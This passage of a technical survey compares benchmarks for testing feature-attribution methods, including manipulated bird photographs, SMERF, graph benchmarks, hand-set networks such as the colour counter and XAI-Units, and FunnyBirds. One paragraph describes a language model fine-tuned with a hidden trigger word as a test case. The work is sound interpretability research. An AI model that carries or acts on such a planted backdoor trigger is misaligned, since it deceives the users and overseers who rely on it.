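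The procedure also accounts for networks that rely on the absence of a feature. Suppose positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify a photograph as negative if there is no watermark there. Zhou and colleagues therefore count every region that any manipulation could have changed as relevant, including regions left unchanged in the photograph being examined. This would have corrected the reference for thorny plants in an8Flower, where the network may have relied on the absence of balls.

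### What accuracy can't say about scores

When r is 0.5, the original photograph contains no information about the label, so Zhou and colleagues expect nearly all the attribution to fall on the manipulated region. The network's accuracy supports this expectation for its predicted labels, but attribution methods usually explain its scores instead.

Suppose a network's score is 4w − 2 + b, where w is 1 if there is a watermark and 0 if there isn't, and b is a number between −1 and 1 that depends on the bird. The network predicts the positive class when the score is positive. The watermark always determines the sign of the score, so accuracy is 100 per cent. For a photograph with w = 1 and b = 1, measured from a baseline where both are zero, the watermark contributes 4 and the bird contributes 1, so a faithful method would put 20 per cent of its attribution on the bird. Training makes such a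 network less likely, because the bird adds noise to the score, but perfect accuracy doesn't rule it out.

A network may also need pixels outside the marked region, as with shapes of random colours. For example, if the manipulation brightens part of a photograph, the network can detect this more easily by comparing that part with its surroundings, which then act as a suppressor variable. A watermark is easier to recognize by itself, so it provides a cleaner reference.

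### How the methods did on manipulated photographs

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-34 networks with r at 0.5, each on a random pair of similar species with one of five manipulations: blurring, a brightness change, a hue shift, noise or a watermark. The researchers tested gradient maps, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP on the 70 networks that were more than 95 per cent accurate.

None of the methods consistently put nearly all its attribution on the manipulated region. SHAP did best, putting an average of 69 per cent there when the region covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random map would have put 40 per cent there. The two problems with scores and surroundings probably don't explain all of such a large shortfall, but the paper gives no way to separate their effects from errors in the methods.

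The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was absent. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network predicts the negative class unless it detects a watermark. LIME can hide a visible watermark by greying out patches, but it can't add a missing one. The maps may therefore mislead people about why the network made a negative prediction.

The researchers also followed the networks through training. As a network's accuracy rises, it must rely more on the manipulation, so the share of attribution there should rise too. Only SHAP on watermarks showed this rise clearly. SHAP also gave more attribution to more visible watermarks, even though the label depended on faint and visible ones in the same way, which is a disadvantage when searching for faint artefacts that people have overlooked.

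In a further experiment, they varied r from 0.5 to 1, so that the birds became increasingly informative. To decide how much attribution the manipulation should get, they used Shapley values for accuracy. Let a(M) be the network's accuracy with only the manipulated region available, a(O) its accuracy with only the rest of the picture, and a(M, O) its accuracy with both. With neither, it is right half the time. The manipulation's value is the average of what it adds on its own and what it adds to the rest:

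v(M) = ½ · [a(M) − 0.5 + a(M, O) − a(O)]

Zhou and colleagues set a(M) and a(M, O) equal to the network's accuracy p, and cap a(O) at r. Dividing by the total value, p − 0.5, gives the manipulation a share of at least (2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1). For a perfect network (p = 1), this lower bound is 1.5 − r.

| Probability of keeping the label, r | Best accuracy without the manipulation | Smallest share for the manipulation |
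|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.5 |

In the last row, r is 1, so the birds and the watermark both predict the label perfectly, as the circle and the square did. A network that ignored the watermark would still classify every image correctly, and the watermark's correct share would be 0, not at least 0.5. The formula excludes this network because it is based on the assumption that the manipulation alone would be enough for the network to keep its full accuracy. That is plausible for two terns that are hard to tell apart, but less so for a tern and a crow, which the experiment also included.

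The researchers trained 120 networks for this comparison, all more than 95 per cent accurate. For watermarks, SHAP's attribution fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient stayed in the predicted range only for photographs that had the watermark. The other manipulations showed no such pattern, even with SHAP. The range concerns accuracy over many photographs, while SHAP explains one output at a time. A mismatch at high r is therefore weaker evidence against a method than a failure to find the manipulation at r = 0.5.

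### Attention weights and rationales

Zhou and colleagues applied the same idea to 12,000 beer reviews. They gave the reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The networks were more than 97 per cent accurate, so they must have been using the articles.

They first tested attention, the weights a network gives its internal representations of the words when it combines them. People often read these weights as importance scores. In the first network, articles made up 7.9 per cent of the words and received 8.6 per cent of the attention. Over 11 training runs, articles received 10.3 per cent of the attention on average.

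In a harder version, only the articles in one half of each review matched the label. The articles in the other half were all the same randomly chosen word. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0 per cent of the attention on average, and the uninformative ones received 12.6 per cent. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9 per cent on average, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points over the 11 runs.

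The network's design may explain the poor result. Before attention is applied, another part of the network processes the review in both directions, so the representation of "beer" can already contain information about the word "the" before it. High attention on "beer" could then accurately reflect how heavily the network weighted that representation and still be a poor guide to which words the output depended on.

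The second test concerned rationale models, in which a selector picks some of the words and a classifier sees only those. Zhou and colleagues trained one version of the selector with reinforcement learning and another with a smooth approximation of the choice. When all the articles were informative, both versions selected them almost perfectly, except that the smooth version at its lowest selection rate tended to pick the first few words of the review.

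When only half the articles were informative, the models still selected almost only articles, but the version trained with reinforcement learning in particular missed some informative ones and included uninformative ones. A rationale therefore guarantees that the classifier read no other words, but not that it used every word in the rationale.

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing an attribution method before using it to explain a real model, by training a network that must use a known feature and checking whether the method finds it. This is a useful precaution for a single feature, such as a hospital's watermark on its X-rays, but it doesn't test whether the method can handle a network that combines several features.

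### Checking every combination of objects

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) presents SMERF, a benchmark designed for such combinations. Its pictures are 64×64 pixels, with white objects at random positions on a black background. Each picture contains the letter A, the letter B or no letter, and may also contain a large box, a small box or both. Kim and colleagues generate a separate group of pictures for each of the 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations.

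A rule assigns a label to each group. In one of the two simple rules, the label depends on whether there is a large box, and in the other it depends on which letter appears. In the first complex rule, the label is 1 only if both boxes are present. Four others are conditional. In one of these, the label depends on the small box if there is a large box, and on the letter otherwise. The researchers leave out any group to which a rule gives no label.

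The circle and the square were a problem because they always appeared together. Here the objects also appear separately, and the researchers test the network on new pictures from every group. Two groups may differ only in the small box, so comparing the network's answers for them shows whether the small box changes the label it gives. Accuracy was 100 per cent in every group for the simple rules, and at least 90 per cent, usually above 97, for the complex rules. These figures are much stronger evidence that the network follows the rule than a single overall accuracy would be, although a network that mislabels 10 per cent of the pictures in one group isn't following the rule exactly.

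Kim and colleagues tested ten attribution methods, some in several versions. Their main measure is the share of attribution on the relevant objects, and they count a share above 0.5 as a success. They also measure the share on the irrelevant objects.

With the simple rules, most methods averaged above 0.5, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation did not. Only one version of DeepLIFT succeeded in every group that contained both relevant and irrelevant objects. For all methods, the share on the relevant object was lower when the picture also contained irrelevant objects.

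With the complex rules, the average share of attribution on the relevant objects fell for every method. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT, which had done well before, stayed close to 0.5, while Grad-CAM and DeepSHAP (a version of SHAP for neural networks) fell further. More attribution went to the irrelevant objects, in some cases almost half. Among the complex rules, only one version of LRP succeeded in every group, and only on the rule requiring both boxes. Integrated Gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a person couldn't have told from its maps which rule the network had learned.

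The networks for the complex rules were larger than those for the simple ones, which could have affected the comparison. But Kim and colleagues found similar drops with two standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16, and with networks trained to resist adversarial noise. When they replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, the worst results fell below 0.5 for every method, even with the simple rules.

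But part of the decline may come from the reference. Under the conditional rule described above, pictures with a large box and the letter B, but no small box, have the label 0. Kim and colleagues mark only the large box as relevant in these pictures, because the letter doesn't matter when the large box is present. For this rule, 13 of the 15 versions of the methods had their worst result on this group.

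Exact SHAP scores would disagree with that reference. The rule doesn't label an empty picture, so we assume the network outputs 0 for it. If the letter is added first, it raises the output from 0 to 1, and the box then lowers it to 0. If the box is added first, neither changes the output. Averaged over the two orders, the letter's effect is 0.5 and the box's is −0.5. If we ignore the signs, half of the attribution belongs on the letter, which the benchmark would count as an error. Occlusion would agree with the benchmark, because removing the letter changes nothing and removing the box changes the output to 1.

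Like Zhou and colleagues' bound, the group-by-group test checks labels, not scores. An irrelevant letter could lower the score for class 1 from 0.99 to 0.90 without changing the label in any picture. In that case, some of the attribution that moved to irrelevant objects may have been faithful. Kim and colleagues could have checked this with the pictures they already had by comparing the network's average scores between groups that differ in one object.

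### Several right answers in a graph

Researchers have met the same difficulty with graph neural networks. These networks take a graph, which is a set of nodes joined by edges, and classify each node by repeatedly combining information from its neighbours. In one common kind of benchmark, the designers attach small patterns, such as a five-node house, to a larger random graph. A node's label depends on its place in the house, and the reference marks the whole house. But a network might recognize the node at the top of the roof from the triangle it belongs to, without using the two nodes at the bottom.

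*Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) lists generating synthetic data as one of three areas where evaluations of these explanations go wrong. *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong* (Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer, 2021) identifies redundant evidence as one of the pitfalls of such comparisons. *GNNInterpreter* (2022) describes how a prediction can have several valid explanations, so a method that finds one of them scores poorly if the benchmark accepts only another.

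Suppose a network has to predict whether a person in a contact graph has met anyone who is infected, and the person has met two infected people. Either contact justifies the answer. If the ground truth marks only the first contact, a method that correctly attributes the answer to the second will appear to fail. Accepting either contact would fix this, but a method could then pass by picking the first contact when the network had used the second. A tester would therefore still have to find out which contact the network used.

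Low accuracy makes it less certain that a network uses the designed features. *GraphFramEx* (2022) lists accuracies from 0.81 to 1.00 for the networks that Faber and colleagues used to test gradient maps, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and two methods designed for graphs. A network that is right 81 per cent of the time may not have learned any complete version of the intended rule.

*GNNInterpreter* uses no reference. It generates a graph for each class and checks that the network assigns the graph to that class with a score close to 1. This shows that the features in the generated graph are sufficient, but not which features the network used for a particular prediction. As the paper acknowledges, a network may detect several different features of the same class.

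### Which errors each safeguard can prove

The safeguards support different claims about a feature, and those claims determine which mistakes a benchmark can fairly count against an attribution method.

| Evidence about the network | The feature is used | Nothing else is used | How much the feature counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| High accuracy alone | Only if nothing else could replace it | No | No |
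| Random labels (r = 0.5) and high accuracy | Yes | Nearly, for labels | Nearly all of the accuracy above chance |
| Partly changed labels (0.5 < r < 1) and accuracy above r | Yes | No | A minimum contribution to accuracy |
| High accuracy for every combination of objects | Yes, if it changes the label | Nearly, for labels | No |

When a tester knows only that a feature is used, a method that gives it no attribution has probably missed something. Attribution to other features isn't necessarily an error, because the network may use them too. With random labels or a check of every combination, the tester has good reason to question a map that puts most of its attribution elsewhere. That reason is stronger if the tester has also checked that the network's scores don't change when the supposedly irrelevant objects do.

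Neither safeguard provides the per-pixel amounts needed to compute SIM and KL divergence. The bound on accuracy treats the manipulated region as a whole, and SMERF treats each object as a whole, so neither can show whether the network used a watermark's first letter or its last. Zhang and colleagues set the network's weights by hand instead of training it, to get a reference for individual pixels.

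## Networks with hand-set weights

If a benchmark's designer sets the network's weights as well as generating the pictures, we can read which features the network uses from its weights instead of inferring them from its accuracy. We know that the earlier example f = 2·x1 + x2·x3 ignores x4 because x4 doesn't appear in it, and we can be just as certain about every pixel with a hand-set network. The Rashomon objection doesn't apply because it concerns what training might have produced.

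Researchers tested explanations on transparent models well before AttributionLab. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists twelve works that do this with models such as linear regressions, decision trees and small neural networks with manually set parameters. Zhang and colleagues built their network from the same kinds of layers as an ordinary image classifier, so that it would belong to the class of models people use attribution methods on.

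### A network that counts coloured pixels

Each picture has a dark grey background (RGB 20, 20, 20) and four patches in different colours. Each patch is a triangle, a square or a circle. Every pixel inside a patch has a 50% chance of taking the patch's colour and otherwise stays grey, so about half of each patch is background. The network has to classify each picture by the colour with the most pixels.

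An RGB colour consists of three whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the basic component is a detector for one whole number. It starts with a unit that outputs 1 if x is above i and 0 otherwise:

A_i(x) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

A whole number is 5 if it is above 4 but not above 5. The detector for 5 is therefore

D_5(x) = ReLU(A_4(x) − A_5(x))

| x | ReLU(x − 4) | ReLU(x − 5) | ReLU(x − 6) | A_4 | A_5 | D_5 |
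|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To detect a colour (R, G, B), the network adds three such detectors and subtracts 2:

C(r, g, b) = ReLU(D_R(r) + D_G(g) + D_B(b) − 2)

The result is 1 if all three numbers match and 0 if any of them doesn't.

The next layers count the matches. In the simplest version, convolutional filters with all their weights set to 1 add up small blocks of pixels, then blocks of blocks, until there is one total per colour. Training is unlikely to produce such uniform weights, so Zhang and colleagues also made a version with uneven ones. For example, three filters might give a pixel the weights 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The following layer adds their outputs, so the pixel still counts exactly once. Fully connected layers, included only to give the network the usual structure, then pass the totals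 on unchanged, and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

A second network counts the white pixels on a black background and outputs the remainder when the count is divided by 30, so 100 white pixels give 10. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters, compared with 10 layers and 1,227,594 parameters in ResNet-8, a small standard network.

### Which pixels count, and by how much

Two properties make the design a reference for single pixels. Sensitivity means that adding any coloured pixel to the background, or removing one, changes the output, and symmetry means that every such pixel changes it by the same amount. The reference map therefore assigns 1 to each pixel of the winning colour, −1 to each pixel of the other three colours and 0 to the background. Unlike the masks in most synthetic datasets, it includes the sign and size of each pixel's contribution.

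Symmetry holds exactly for the totals, since each pixel adds 1 to the total for its colour, but it doesn't hold for the probabilities. Suppose three colours have 5, 3 and 1 pixels, which gives the winner a probability of 0.87. Removing a pixel of the second colour raises this to 0.94, while removing the only pixel of the third colour raises it to 0.88. The effects differ by a factor of about eight, but the reference assigns −1 to both pixels. The reference is safer for positive evidence, because pixels of the winning colour are interchangeable.

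### What a failed test proves

Zhang and colleagues call a method faithful for a class of networks if its maps reach a certain score on every network in the class. A single failure is therefore enough to refute a claim of faithfulness. Passing on one network proves little, because the method may fail on another and nobody can check them all.

Their score is a version of F1 that needs no cut-off. Precision is the share of attribution on relevant pixels, and recall is the average attribution on those pixels after scaling the largest score to 1. Recall is therefore lower when the scores on relevant pixels are uneven. If a map gives one of ten relevant pixels a score of 1, the other nine 0.2, and all other pixels 0, precision is 1 but recall is 0.28, so F1 is 0.44, below the pass mark of 0.5. This result is fair only if the ten pixels are equally relevant.

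Integrated Gradients and occlusion both failed with a black baseline and passed with the true background colour, although the two colours differ by only 20 of 255 brightness levels. The black baseline fails because the network has extra channels that respond to any colour except the background and the ones it counts. These channels feed into the counter with random weights, to imitate the erratic behaviour of a trained network on unfamiliar pictures. However, Integrated Gradients passes with the right baseline partly because background pixels then get a score of zero whatever the network does, as they did with the grey baseline on CLEVR-XAI.

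LIME's result depended on how it divided the picture into patches. It failed with the Felzenszwalb algorithm, passed at 0.5 but not at 0.6 with Quickshift, and passed at both with the segmentation model SAM. LIME could not have scored very well with any of them, because even if it found the winning patch perfectly and marked it evenly, half the marked pixels would be background, giving a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67.

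DeepSHAP identified the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign. It passed when Zhang and colleagues ignored the signs and failed when they scored positive or negative evidence separately. They used a black baseline and report no run with the true background colour, so the baseline may partly explain the errors. But we would expect a bad baseline to put attribution on the background too, and DeepSHAP put little there.

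Grad-CAM and IBA (information bottleneck attribution) passed for positive evidence only. Neither method produces negative scores. IBA masks the network's internal activity to find what the prediction depends on. Zhang and colleagues also blurred the reference for both methods to allow for their coarse maps.

On the network that counts white pixels, where black is the true background, Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepSHAP were almost perfect. They could hardly be perfect on every picture, because the reference gives each white pixel a 1 even when completeness requires the scores to sum to zero. This happens with 90 white pixels, where the remainder is 0, the same as for an all-black picture.

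### Deletion tests against a known answer

A hand-set network can also be used to check other tests of attribution methods. Zhang and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by their F1 against the reference, then ranked them again with three tests that need no reference, Deletion, Insertion and Sensitivity-N. Deletion is an ordinary deletion test. Insertion starts from a blank picture and restores pixels according to their attribution scores. Sensitivity-N removes random sets of N pixels and checks whether the change in the output matches the attribution of the removed pixels. All three tests used black as the replacement colour.

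The table shows the published rank correlations between each test and the known answer.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Sensitivity-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts erratically to unseen colours | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Does not | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.81 |

An unseen colour can mislead such a test. Suppose a picture has four red pixels and three blue ones, which gives red a probability of 0.73. A tester paints one background pixel black, and an erratic channel adds 2 to the total for blue. The probability of red drops to 0.27. Replacing a red pixel with the background colour would have lowered it only to 0.50, so the irrelevant pixel looks more important than a relevant one.

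The mechanism is convincing, but the correlations are weaker evidence for it than they seem. According to the ranks in the appendix, the Deletion test put the eight methods in the same order on both networks, so its agreement with the known answer can only have changed because the ranking by F1 changed. That ranking changed partly because Zhang and colleagues used only the positive pixels as the reference for the first network, but both positive and negative pixels for the second. IBA, which gives no negative scores, fell from second place to last in the F1 ranking. With Insertion, the main change was that DeepSHAP rose from last place to first.

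The correlations recalculated from the printed ranks also differ from the published ones. They are −0.36, −0.19 and 0.02 for the erratic network and 0.76, 0.67 and 0.43 for the other one. The difference between the networks has the same direction as in the published results but a different size. The appendix describes the second network as still susceptible to unseen colours, which contradicts the title of that section.

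The experiment therefore supports the old suspicion that deletion tests can rank methods badly, but it doesn't measure how much of the error comes from unfamiliar pictures. A tester could measure that by using the same reference for both networks and repeating the tests with the true background colour as the replacement. The correlations in the white-pixel setting were 0.94, 0.98 and 1.00, but Zhang and colleagues had adapted the tests for that setting to count the steps at which removing a pixel changed the output. This amounts to counting white pixels, which the reference also does.

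### Networks built from logical rules

Guidotti's *Evaluating Local Explanation Methods on Ground Truth* (2021) had already introduced generators of synthetic classifiers with known explanations, including an image classifier that needed no training. *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods* (Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev, 2023) points out that this image classifier is linear. On a linear model, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP all give a feature its weight times its difference from the baseline. Such a model can therefore reveal faulty software or careless sampling, but not how the methods differ when features interact.

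Brandt and colleagues' own convolutional network is non-linear because it consists of logic gates. An AND unit adds its two inputs and subtracts 1, an OR unit adds them and caps the result at 1, and a NOT unit subtracts its input from 1. The pictures contain small patterns on a 3×3 grid. One class requires the pattern at a certain position, another requires it at exactly one of two positions, and another requires it to be missing from four positions. Brandt and colleagues get the reference map by tracing the influence back from the output. AND and NOT pass the full amount to each input, and OR divides it among its active inputs.

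Each of the 14 methods tested received a score from 0 to 1 that combined precision and recall for positive and negative evidence. Integrated Gradients scored 0.94, the gradient multiplied by the input 0.90, SmoothGrad 0.67, occlusion 0.61, Grad-CAM 0.46 and LIME 0.41. Grad-CAM highlighted the pattern everywhere it occurred, even when only one position mattered, because it uses the final convolutional layer and this network distinguishes between positions after that layer.

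No method fully explained the pictures whose class was defined by the absence of a pattern at four positions. Brandt and colleagues trace this to inactive units, because most methods pass no signal back through them. Integrated Gradients also has a problem with its baseline. The all-black baseline picture has no pattern at the four positions either, so it belongs to the same class. The output is therefore the same at the baseline and at the input, which forces the scores to sum to zero.

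Brandt, Strisciuglio and colleagues (2027) add a hand-designed vision transformer in *BEAM*, presented at a conference in August 2026. They again find that attribution methods highlight every instance of a concept when only some count, and don't explain a class defined by something's absence. They also report errors on non-linear relationships and a gap between the accuracy of positive and negative evidence. Several of these failures are therefore not limited to the 2023 network, though overlapping teams designed both.

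### One behaviour at a time

A unit test checks one small piece of a program. *XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to attribution methods. It pairs small hand-set networks with numerical datasets, and each pair isolates one behaviour. In one pair, a feature cancels the effect of another, much as a recent dose of a fever-reducing drug makes a normal temperature less reassuring.

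The table gives the mean squared error against the reference for four of the networks. In the "meaningful zero" network, the value 0 changes the output. The "AND" network requires every feature to be true. Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate SHAP scores, and KernelSHAP does so by fitting a weighted linear model.

| Method | Cancellation | Interaction | Meaningful zero | AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
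| Integrated Gradients | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 |

KernelSHAP and Shapley sampling estimate the same quantity, so KernelSHAP's much larger error on AND must come mostly from poor estimation. Other errors depend on how Lee and colleagues define the reference. When one feature would add 2 to the output but another cancels it, their reference gives the first feature 2 and the second −2. Integrated Gradients gives both zero on the hand-set network, because the cancellation switches off the hidden units. Exact SHAP scores would be 1 and −1, since the features affect the output only if the cancelling one is added second. These scores would have a quarter of the squared error of the zeros, or 0.044,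 which is close to the 0.055 for Shapley sampling. Most of Shapley sampling's error may therefore come from using a different rule for assigning credit rather than from poor estimation.

The test with meaningful zeros has a more serious flaw. Lee and colleagues give the example of a heart rate of zero, which matters to a medical prediction and should get a non-zero score. But their reference is the change in the output when the feature is set to zero, so it is always zero for a feature that is already zero. The perfect scores in that column therefore don't show that a method can explain a meaningful zero.

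Tests with XAI-Units revealed a fault in how the popular library Captum implements DeepLIFT. In one network, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the probabilities. Captum's DeepLIFT gave these features large attributions, with an error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues found that Captum applied a normalization step to the probabilities, whereas the original description of DeepLIFT applies it to the class scores before the softmax. Correcting this reduced the error to zero. Before the correction, the error on networks trained for the same task was only 0.002, so the fault would have been easy to miss in tests on those networks alone.

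### Real molecules and language transformers

Networks with hand-set weights can also be used on real data. In *WOMBAT*, Matuszek, Zieliński and colleagues (2026) set the weights of 14 graph networks by hand, each to detect a particular group of connected atoms in real molecules. They tested each network on more than five million molecules that lack its group and found no errors. They also designed the networks so that setting an atom's features to zero has the same effect as removing the atom, which makes zero a neutral baseline.

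Matuszek and colleagues built two versions of each network that differ only in the last step, where one takes the maximum over all atoms and the other combines them with a smooth version of "or". Both classify the molecules perfectly. Integrated Gradients ranked all the relevant atoms above all the others in every test molecule for 11 of the 14 groups with the smooth version, but for only one with the maximum. They attribute the difference to the way a maximum routes gradients. Integrated Gradients also depends on inputs between the baseline and the molecule. These inputs don't correspond to real molecules, and the two versions can give different outputs for them. Knowing which atoms determine the classification therefore isn't enough to predict how a gradient method will behave.

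For language models, researchers can compile a program into a transformer's weights. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language modelled on a transformer's operations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists such models as one way to get benchmarks with known answers. So far, researchers seem to have used compiled models to study a network's internal parts, not to test feature attribution.

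*Same Function, Different Mechanism* (2026) compiles two programs that detect an "a" followed by a "b". One checks the pair with a single rule, and the other combines separate checks for each letter. Their outputs agree at all 98 positions in the 30 possible sequences of up to four letters. An occlusion test that swapped one letter for the other would give both programs identical scores, but a gradient method might not.

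Lee and colleagues instead fine-tuned a language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to respond to the word "Bumfuzzle" with a single Chinese character. Removing one word at a time scored only 0.078 on their measure of how much attribution falls on the trigger word. On a second model, trained harder to obey the trigger, the same method scored 1.000, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.040. But the harder training had cut accuracy on school maths problems from 49.8 per cent in the original model to 8.0 per cent, making the second model the least like one that people would use.

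### How much the artificial design matters

Every hand-set network involves the same trade-off, and Brandt and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up realism for ground truth. The colour counter clearly differs from a trained network. Its detector for 5 rises from 0 to 1 between 4 and 5, then falls back to 0 between 5 and 6. At exactly 5, a small change in either direction lowers the output, so there is no single gradient and the software has to choose one. A detector for 255 stays at zero as a pixel's red value rises from 20 to 254, whereas a trained network would normally respond to a range of reds.

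This weakens the argument that one failure is enough. A failure on the colour counter refutes the claim that a method is faithful for every convolutional network, but people who apply the method to trained networks don't need such a broad claim. Zhang and colleagues reply that their networks use standard layers, and that the maps have similar faults on VGG16, a network trained on photographs. DeepSHAP, for instance, gives opposite signs to neighbouring pixels of similar colour on both. However, they compared the maps by eye, and nobody knows the right signs for VGG16.

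XAI-Units offers a more direct comparison because Lee and colleagues also trained networks on the same tasks. On the cancellation task, the error of Integrated Gradients was 0.175 on the hand-set network and 0.060 on the trained ones. They suspect that training spreads the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The hand-set network seems to have exaggerated a real weakness of Integrated Gradients. But the trained networks didn't learn the task perfectly, so the reference is less certain for them.

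A possible compromise is to make compiled networks more like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes a collection of 86 programs and transformers. The transformers have trained weights instead of the compiler's tidy ones, but they are trained to respond to internal interventions as the compiled networks do. Testing attribution methods on such networks would show which failures persist with more realistic weights. The results still might not apply to other architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), which compares 13 methods on eight trained networks, finds that rankings from convolutional networks don't reliably carry over to transformers.

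However realistic the network, the choice of baseline would remain open. The reference attribution for the colour counter gives background pixels a score of zero, but if one of them turned red, the network's total for red would rise. The score of zero is correct only if "absent" means "background-coloured", and Integrated Gradients did well when its baseline used the same definition.

That definition is natural for a network that counts coloured pixels, since an empty picture contains no evidence for any colour. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where the network scores the classes equally. The empty picture meets this condition, but so does a picture with 50 pixels of each colour. If the second picture is the baseline, replacing one of its red pixels with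 a grey one lowers the total for red, so a faithful map would give the grey pixel a negative score for red.

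## Measuring importance by removing parts of a synthetic object

We know which features a hand-set network uses because its designer wrote the weights. For a trained network, we can measure how much it relies on each part of an object by removing the part and recording how far the class score falls. This works even if the network doesn't use the features its designers intended. If it recognizes a synthetic bird by the tail alone, removing the beak leaves the score unchanged, so the beak's reference importance is zero. The method also works for a poor classifier, because it measures what the network actually does.

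Deletion tests on photographs also measure importance by removing parts of the image, but blacked-out pixels can make a network behave erratically. A rendering program can instead redraw the object without the part, showing whatever was behind it. The training set can also include incomplete objects, so that the network has been trained on images like the altered one. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth built a benchmark on this idea in *FunnyBirds* (2023). *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests a new attribution method on three of their trained networks, and *ProtoQuant* (2026) uses the same dataset to compare prototype networks.

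### How the birds and species are made

Hesse and colleagues modelled four beaks, three kinds of eyes, four kinds of feet, nine tails and six kinds of wings. A species is one combination of these five parts on a neutral body. The researchers drew 50 of the 2,592 possible species at random. The renderer varies the viewpoint and the lighting and scatters objects in the background. The dataset has 50,000 training pictures and 500 test pictures, of which a human expert classified 97.4 per cent correctly.

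In half of the training pictures, the researchers removed between zero and five parts at random. An incomplete bird may fit several species, and the network has to learn that these are equally likely. If two species differ only in the tail, for example, the network should give each a probability of one half when the tail is missing. Every complete bird has all five parts, so removing one can't turn it into a complete bird of another species. Hesse and colleagues also checked that with all five parts gone, a network can only guess, so the background doesn't reveal the species.

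The importance of a part p in a picture x is then

g_p = f(x) − f(x without p)

where f is the network's score for the bird's species before the softmax. If the score is 12 for the whole bird, 8 without the beak and 11.5 without the eyes, the beak has an importance of 4 and the eyes have 0.5.

### The tests

To compare a saliency map with these values, Hesse and colleagues widen each part's mask slightly to include the part's edges, then add up the attribution inside it. The comparison therefore uses five totals per picture rather than thousands of pixel values.

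The single-deletion test measures whether the map ranks the parts in the right order of importance. Suppose the true importances are 4 for the beak, 3 for the tail, 2 for the wings, 1 for the feet and 0.5 for the eyes, and a map gives these parts 0.30, 0.20, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. The map wrongly puts the wings first, so the rank correlation ρ is 0.7. The test rescales this to (1 + ρ)/2, which gives 0.85, and averages this score over all test pictures. A random order would score 0.5 on average.

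This is the benchmark's measure of correctness. Five other tests cover completeness and contrastivity. Four of those five require a list of the parts that a map marks as important, meaning those with more than a certain share of the total attribution.

| Test | When a map scores well |
|---|---|
| Controlled synthetic data check | The marked parts include a set that is enough to identify the species |
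| Preservation check | The network's answer stays the same when only the marked parts remain |
| Deletion check | The answer changes when the marked parts are gone |
| Distractibility | The map leaves out parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5 per cent |
| Target sensitivity | Maps for two other species each highlight the parts that the bird shares with that species |

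A map that marked every part would score perfectly on the first two tests and very well on the third, so the completeness score weights distractibility as heavily as those three tests combined. Contrastivity is the target-sensitivity score. The overall score is the mean of completeness, correctness and contrastivity.

The controlled synthetic data check is the only one that relies on the designer's intentions. It assumes that an accurate network must use at least one set of parts that identifies the species. The preservation, deletion and single-deletion tests depend on how the network responds when parts are removed.

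### Scores by method and network

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows four methods on two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and VGG16, and one transformer, ViT-B/16. RISE masks random parts of the picture many times and scores each pixel by the network's average output when that pixel is visible.

| Method | Correctness, ResNet-50 | Correctness, VGG16 | Correctness, ViT-B/16 | Overall, ResNet-50 | Overall, VGG16 | Overall, ViT-B/16 |
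|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| RISE | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Gradient × input | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Integrated Gradients has the best average overall score of the methods that work on all three networks, although Grad-CAM is slightly ahead of it on VGG16 and far behind it on the transformer. BagNet has the highest overall score, 0.90. This network classifies small patches of the picture separately and adds up the results, so its own heatmap describes it well. A version of LRP designed for transformers scored 0.86.

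LIME's overall score of about 0.3 is misleading. Hesse and colleagues treated its output as a yes-or-no map of important regions. Such a map has no order of importance to test, so they entered zero for correctness and contrastivity. On completeness, LIME scored between 0.86 and 0.91, about the same as Integrated Gradients.

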